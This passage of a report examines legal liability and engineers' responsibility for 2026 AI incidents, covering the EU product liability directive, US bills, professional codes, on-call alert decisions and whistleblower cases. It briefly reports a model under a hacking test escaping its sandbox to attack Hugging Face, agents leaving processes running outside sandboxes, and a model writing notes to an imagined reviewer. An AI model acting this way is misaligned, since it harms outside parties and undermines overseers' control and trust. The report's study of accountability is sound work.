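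Tesla appealed. On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, ifeng reports. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $129 million. The attorneys general argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court failed to apply Florida's legal limit. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such driving systems stalled in committee in March.

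### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It applies to products marketed from December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. A substantial modification can make an older product count as a new one. The new directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity.

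A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. Under the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm this behaviour causes. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the defect came from software updates under the manufacturer's control or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

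Manufacturers have one defence that resembles the argument that a learning system is unpredictable. They can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under their control, although member states may restrict this defence. Proving this is harder for a developer than showing that it did not foresee one particular action by the system.

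Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation for their own losses. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. If a defective agent erased a photographer's family pictures and client files, the photographer could claim for the pictures but not the files.

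| Example | US abnormally dangerous activity | US product liability | New EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model moves a robot arm and injures a visitor | Difficult, because a barrier could prevent it | Unlikely, because nobody sold the model | Possible if the test put the product into service |
| A home agent sold in 2027 erases a family's photographs | Very unlikely | Doubtful | Yes, if the agent was defective |
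| A model under test breaks into a company's servers | Doubtful without physical damage | Unlikely | No, because the victim is a company |

"Putting into service" includes the first commercial use in the EU of a product not yet on the market. Whether an internal test counts is debatable.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and the case for trying again. Until the EU does, a company in Hugging Face's position has to rely mainly on national law.

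### Proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress disagree about whether liability should depend on carelessness. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, which would tie liability to their conduct. Their draft would also override state AI laws. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to hold both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when someone misuses the models.

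In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to strict liability. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 that highlighted civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Civil penalties normally go to the government, so they would not compensate a hacked company. The discussion draft that followed in early December would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

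The attack on Hugging Face was an unintended action against a third party. How much such a company could recover would depend on whether the final law covered purely financial loss and models still being tested, and on which defences it allowed. As of December 4, the act was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. New liability rules rarely apply to earlier conduct, so the act would probably not help the victims of the 2026 incidents.

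## The responsibility of individual engineers

Employees made the decisions that led to the 2026 incidents, such as restarting a test or dismissing an alert, but the resulting lawsuits name companies. In US law, an employee who carelessly injures someone is personally liable even if a manager ordered the act. Victims usually sue the employer, which is also liable for what its employees do at work and has far more money. California employers must normally cover an employee's losses from doing the job. This includes losses from following unlawful orders, unless the employee believed at the time that the orders were unlawful.

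An engineer therefore runs a fairly small risk of paying damages herself if her manager tells her to connect an agent to a network and she thinks the connection is unsafe. She is more likely to lose her job for objecting.

### What the professional codes require

In its 2018 code, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, tells its members to report any sign of a risk that could cause harm. If leaders don't act, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, though members should first assess the situation carefully because a mistaken report can also do harm. For machine learning, the ACM advises that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them frequently as the system changes in use, or not deploy it.

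The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) mainly represents licensed engineers in the United States. Its code requires them to "hold paramount" the safety, health and welfare of the public. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. An engineer whose employer insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards must refuse to sign them, notify the authorities and withdraw from the project.

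| | ACM code | NSPE code | State licensing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can face discipline | ACM members | NSPE members | Anyone the state licenses |
| Duty when a manager overrules a safety concern | Consider reporting it outside the company | Notify the employer and any appropriate authority | Often close to the NSPE's |
| Most serious sanction | Loss of membership | Loss of membership | Loss of the licence, sometimes with a fine |

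The ACM's duty covers more kinds of harm, including harm to privacy, but leaves more to the member's judgment. The NSPE's is firmer, but it assumes that an appropriate authority exists. An engineer worried about a bridge can call the building department, whereas no US agency is responsible for approving an AI company's sandbox before a test. Neither society can do much to an engineer who ignores its code, because AI companies don't require membership and only a state licensing board can stop someone from practising.

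### How the law judges licensed engineers

A licensed engineer must use the skill and care that competent engineers in the same field would ordinarily use in similar circumstances. The engineer does not have to guarantee that the design will work. A claimant usually needs another engineer to testify about what competent practice required and how the defendant fell short. In California, the claimant's lawyer must normally consult such an expert before suing.

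State licensing of engineers mostly doesn't cover machine-learning engineers. States require a licence to offer engineering services to the public, and most states exempt people who work on their own employer's products. That exemption would often apply to AI companies' staff even if a state treated their work as engineering.

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The ACM opposed licensing the following year, calling it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. A national exam followed in 2013, but only 81 people took it in five sittings, and the council that runs US engineering exams dropped it after April 2019. Hardly any employer asked for the licence, so the low turnout is weak evidence of whether licensing would have improved software.

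Unlicensed engineers still have to take reasonable care. Choi explains that courts would adjust this standard to the job but not to the individual's experience. They might expect someone who builds models to know as much as a person with a doctorate in machine learning, and someone who cleans training data to know as much as a college or high school graduate. Courts would hold an unpaid hobbyist who builds models to the same standard as a professional who does.

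### Choi's case for professional liability

Choi thinks debates about AI liability focus on the technology and overlook the people who build it, which allows engineers to distance themselves from the harm they cause. He describes two ways negligence law could correct this.

The first approach treats AI developers as ordinary employees, which gives their employers good reason to buy insurance and defend them in court. However, a company could try to avoid liability by giving much of the work to independent contractors.

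Under the second, AI developers would become professionals, like doctors. Courts would judge them by the customs of their field, and they would probably need malpractice insurance, which insurers did not yet offer them when Choi wrote in 2024. Choi adds that the usual limits on recovering purely financial loss don't apply to professional malpractice. This would mainly help clients. A stranger such as Hugging Face would still have to persuade a court that the engineer owed it a professional duty, and courts are reluctant to extend such duties far beyond the client.

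One objection is that a field without settled methods has no customs for a court to apply. Choi agrees that early attempts at AI standards have been vague. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, for example, lists broad principles but leaves the thresholds to "human judgment". But he replies that the law uses professional custom precisely where experts disagree. Engineers would have to explain in court what their field actually does. Choi also suggests compiling a list of the worst practices, as some organisations already do for cybersecurity.

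Such a list would suit the 2026 incidents well. It could include "running a hacking test without checking whether the sandbox is closed" today. But a jury could also find this negligent under ordinary law, so the example doesn't show that AI needs a new profession.

The other main objection is that licensing would protect incumbents. Choi doubts that a profession needs licences, though he thinks they could screen out people who build shoddy or malicious models. He acknowledges a smaller pool of workers could hurt a country's competitiveness, and suggests a form of diploma privilege to help people already in the field get a licence. That would ease the shortage, but it would also favour staff at the companies whose tests went wrong over newcomers, who would have to qualify. A large company could also pay for its employees' courses and exams more easily than a start-up or a volunteer project.

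A state would do less damage if it required a licence only for the person who approves connecting an unreleased model to outside systems. A company might then need a dozen licensed people instead of thousands. An approver who could lose her licence would have a strong reason to refuse an unsafe request, although a determined manager might look for a more compliant approver.

### An alert during a test run

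Suppose an on-call engineer gets an alert at two in the morning. A hacking test is sending traffic to an address that nobody recognises. Of every 20 such alerts in the past, 19 were false alarms. Stopping the run would waste $40,000 of computing time. If the agent is attacking an outsider, letting it continue until morning would add $2 million of damage. (All these figures are invented.)

Waiting has an expected cost of 0.05 × $2 million = $100,000, so she should stop the run. The two options cost the same when the chance of an attack is

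$40,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 2%.

She should therefore let the run continue only if she can find evidence that brings the chance below 1 in 50.

Her personal incentives, however, favor letting the run continue. In 19 cases out of 20, stopping it will leave her facing annoyed researchers in the morning with no evidence of a problem, while nobody will mention it if she lets it run. A company that judges these decisions by how they turned out will teach its staff to wait rather than stop a run.

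The engineer needs written authority to stop the run without waking a manager, and a command that works. That authority should cover contractors' sandboxes and shared services, because an agent may have left something running outside its own sandbox. It also helps if she can cut the network connection while preserving the run and its logs, since a pause that loses no work is easier to justify.

The engineer should be able to see the purpose of the test, the addresses it may contact, whether its safeguards are off, and any earlier alerts. She can then check in a minute or two whether the address is permitted. If it isn't, and nobody can explain the traffic, she has enough reason to stop the test.

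The people who want the run to continue should have to show that it is safe. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in such cold weather. They could not prove that the rockets' seals would fail, and their managers overruled them. A seal failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

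Nobody should suffer for stopping a run in good faith, even if the alarm proves false. The same protection should cover an engineer who promptly reports her own mistake, but not one who knowingly ignores or hides an alarm.

A written policy may not be enough. Many airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the plane approaches too fast or badly positioned, and promise not to punish them for doing so. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation non-profit, found that crews abandon only about 3% of the landings they should. An AI company could measure its own rate by counting the alerts that met its stopping rule and checking how many led to a stop. That count would have included the case on June 27, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping.

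Anthropic has shown that a company can tolerate some large interruptions to its work. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had started writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. But a company can make such decisions more easily than one employee working alone at night.

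The law gives that employee little help. In 1974, two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to walk on a wire screen high above the floor, less than two weeks after a colleague had fallen through it and died. Whirlpool sent them home without pay. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld the federal rule that protected their refusal, but that rule doesn't cover refusing work because it endangers other people's servers. An AI engineer's power to stop a test therefore depends mostly on her employer's policy.

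### Teams, vendors and managers

One engineer writes an agent's instructions, another maintains the package store, a contractor builds the sandbox and a manager sets the deadline. Each may do a competent job while nobody checks whether the whole arrangement is safe. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980.

Licensing makes one person responsible for the whole design. In 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed changing how the walkways hung from the ceiling, and the change doubled the load on a critical joint. The structural engineers approved the drawings without checking the joint, and later argued that designing it was the fabricator's job. An administrative judge rejected that argument, and two engineers lost their Missouri licences,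 though prosecutors charged nobody.

Nobody held a comparable position when Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access. The contract for a test could name the person who checks the connection and the person at the other company who must see the result. Anthropic already does something similar in training, where environments have owners. During the April freeze, it asked the owners to test and repair their environments, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before going back into use.

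Naming one person also makes it easier to blame someone who had little control. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the car's operator but not the company. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, the way the front of a car absorbs an impact.

Whoever makes a decision should sign for it. An engineer can sign that she tested the connection, but a manager who overrules her objection should sign for overruling it. Managers are liable in negligence for their own mistakes, though not automatically for those of their subordinates. A written objection protects the engineer. It also shows that the company knew of the danger, which could help a claimant prove gross negligence or recklessness, and this may be why some managers would prefer her to raise the matter in conversation.

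### Engineers who objected

In 1972, the San Francisco area's new rail system, BART, fired three engineers who had warned that contractors were not testing its automatic train controls properly. That October, a BART train under automatic control ran off the end of the track at Fremont station and injured several people. The engineers sued, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers supported them in court, arguing that an engineer's employment contract includes a duty to protect the public. The engineers settled before any court ruled on that argument.

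Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a California company that makes humanoid robots. He sued the company in federal court on November 21, 2025, claiming that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* summarises Gruendel's complaint. Gruendel alleges that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force that causes pain, enough to fracture an adult's skull. He says a malfunctioning robot punched a gash a quarter of an inch deep in a steel refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee. He also alleges that Figure dropped a plan to certify its emergency stop, and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. He says executives showed investors a detailed safety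 plan and scaled it back once they had the money.

Figure fired Gruendel on September 2, 2025, citing a change in business direction. It later gave CNBC a different reason, poor performance, and called his allegations "falsehoods". Gruendel says he had received a raise and a good review only weeks before he was fired. The review doesn't prove his allegations about the robots, however, and the public has seen little of Figure's evidence. As of December 6, 2026, no court had tested any of the claims at trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

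DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note, sets out the legal grounds for Gruendel's case against Figure. One California statute protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. Another protects employees who complain about working conditions, and courts presume retaliation if the employer fires them within 90 days of a complaint. Figure can rebut that presumption with evidence of poor performance. Gruendel also claims that his dismissal violated public policy.

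These laws fit Gruendel's case because robots that could injure Figure's own staff raise workplace safety questions. An engineer who complains that a sandbox has an open connection may find it harder to name a law that her employer is breaking.

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, filed a similar suit in June 2026. Kim claims that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, ignored Musk's instructions on safety testing, and that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that xAI did not immediately comment.

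### Whistleblower protection in SB 53

California's SB 53, which also requires incident reports, protects whistleblowers. It took effect in January 2026, too late for Gruendel or Kim to rely on. Its main protection covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

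Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the employer must give the person who reported monthly updates and give its officers and directors quarterly summaries. Such reporting could help with a failure like OpenAI's, in which responders' findings did not reach the leaders who needed them, but a quarterly summary is far too slow for an attack that lasts three days.

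An engineer who had warned about OpenAI's package store in June could not easily have claimed protection under SB 53 by citing the danger of a catastrophe, because the law defines catastrophic risk so narrowly. She would have had a better claim if the company was also breaking its own published safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to follow. Otherwise she would have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Staff at a contractor such as Irregular would probably have to rely on it too, since SB 53 protects the developer's employees. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader and can protect contractors who report breaches of the AI Act.

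### The July 2026 letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Six of them withheld their names. OpenAI had just dropped contract terms that let it threaten departing employees' shares if they criticised the company.

Two years later, on July 28, 2026, AI company employees published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all from companies building advanced models. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the total passed 1,200 within a day. The letter asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately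 pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

The number of signatures shows that concern about the speed of AI development is common inside these companies. It is weaker evidence that employees can safely object to a particular test, because signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed carries little risk. Anthropic distinguishes pacing across the industry, which it says needs coordination with government, from pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when the two conflict. Giving an on-call engineer the power to stop a run is an example of the second kind, so a company can do it without waiting for the government.
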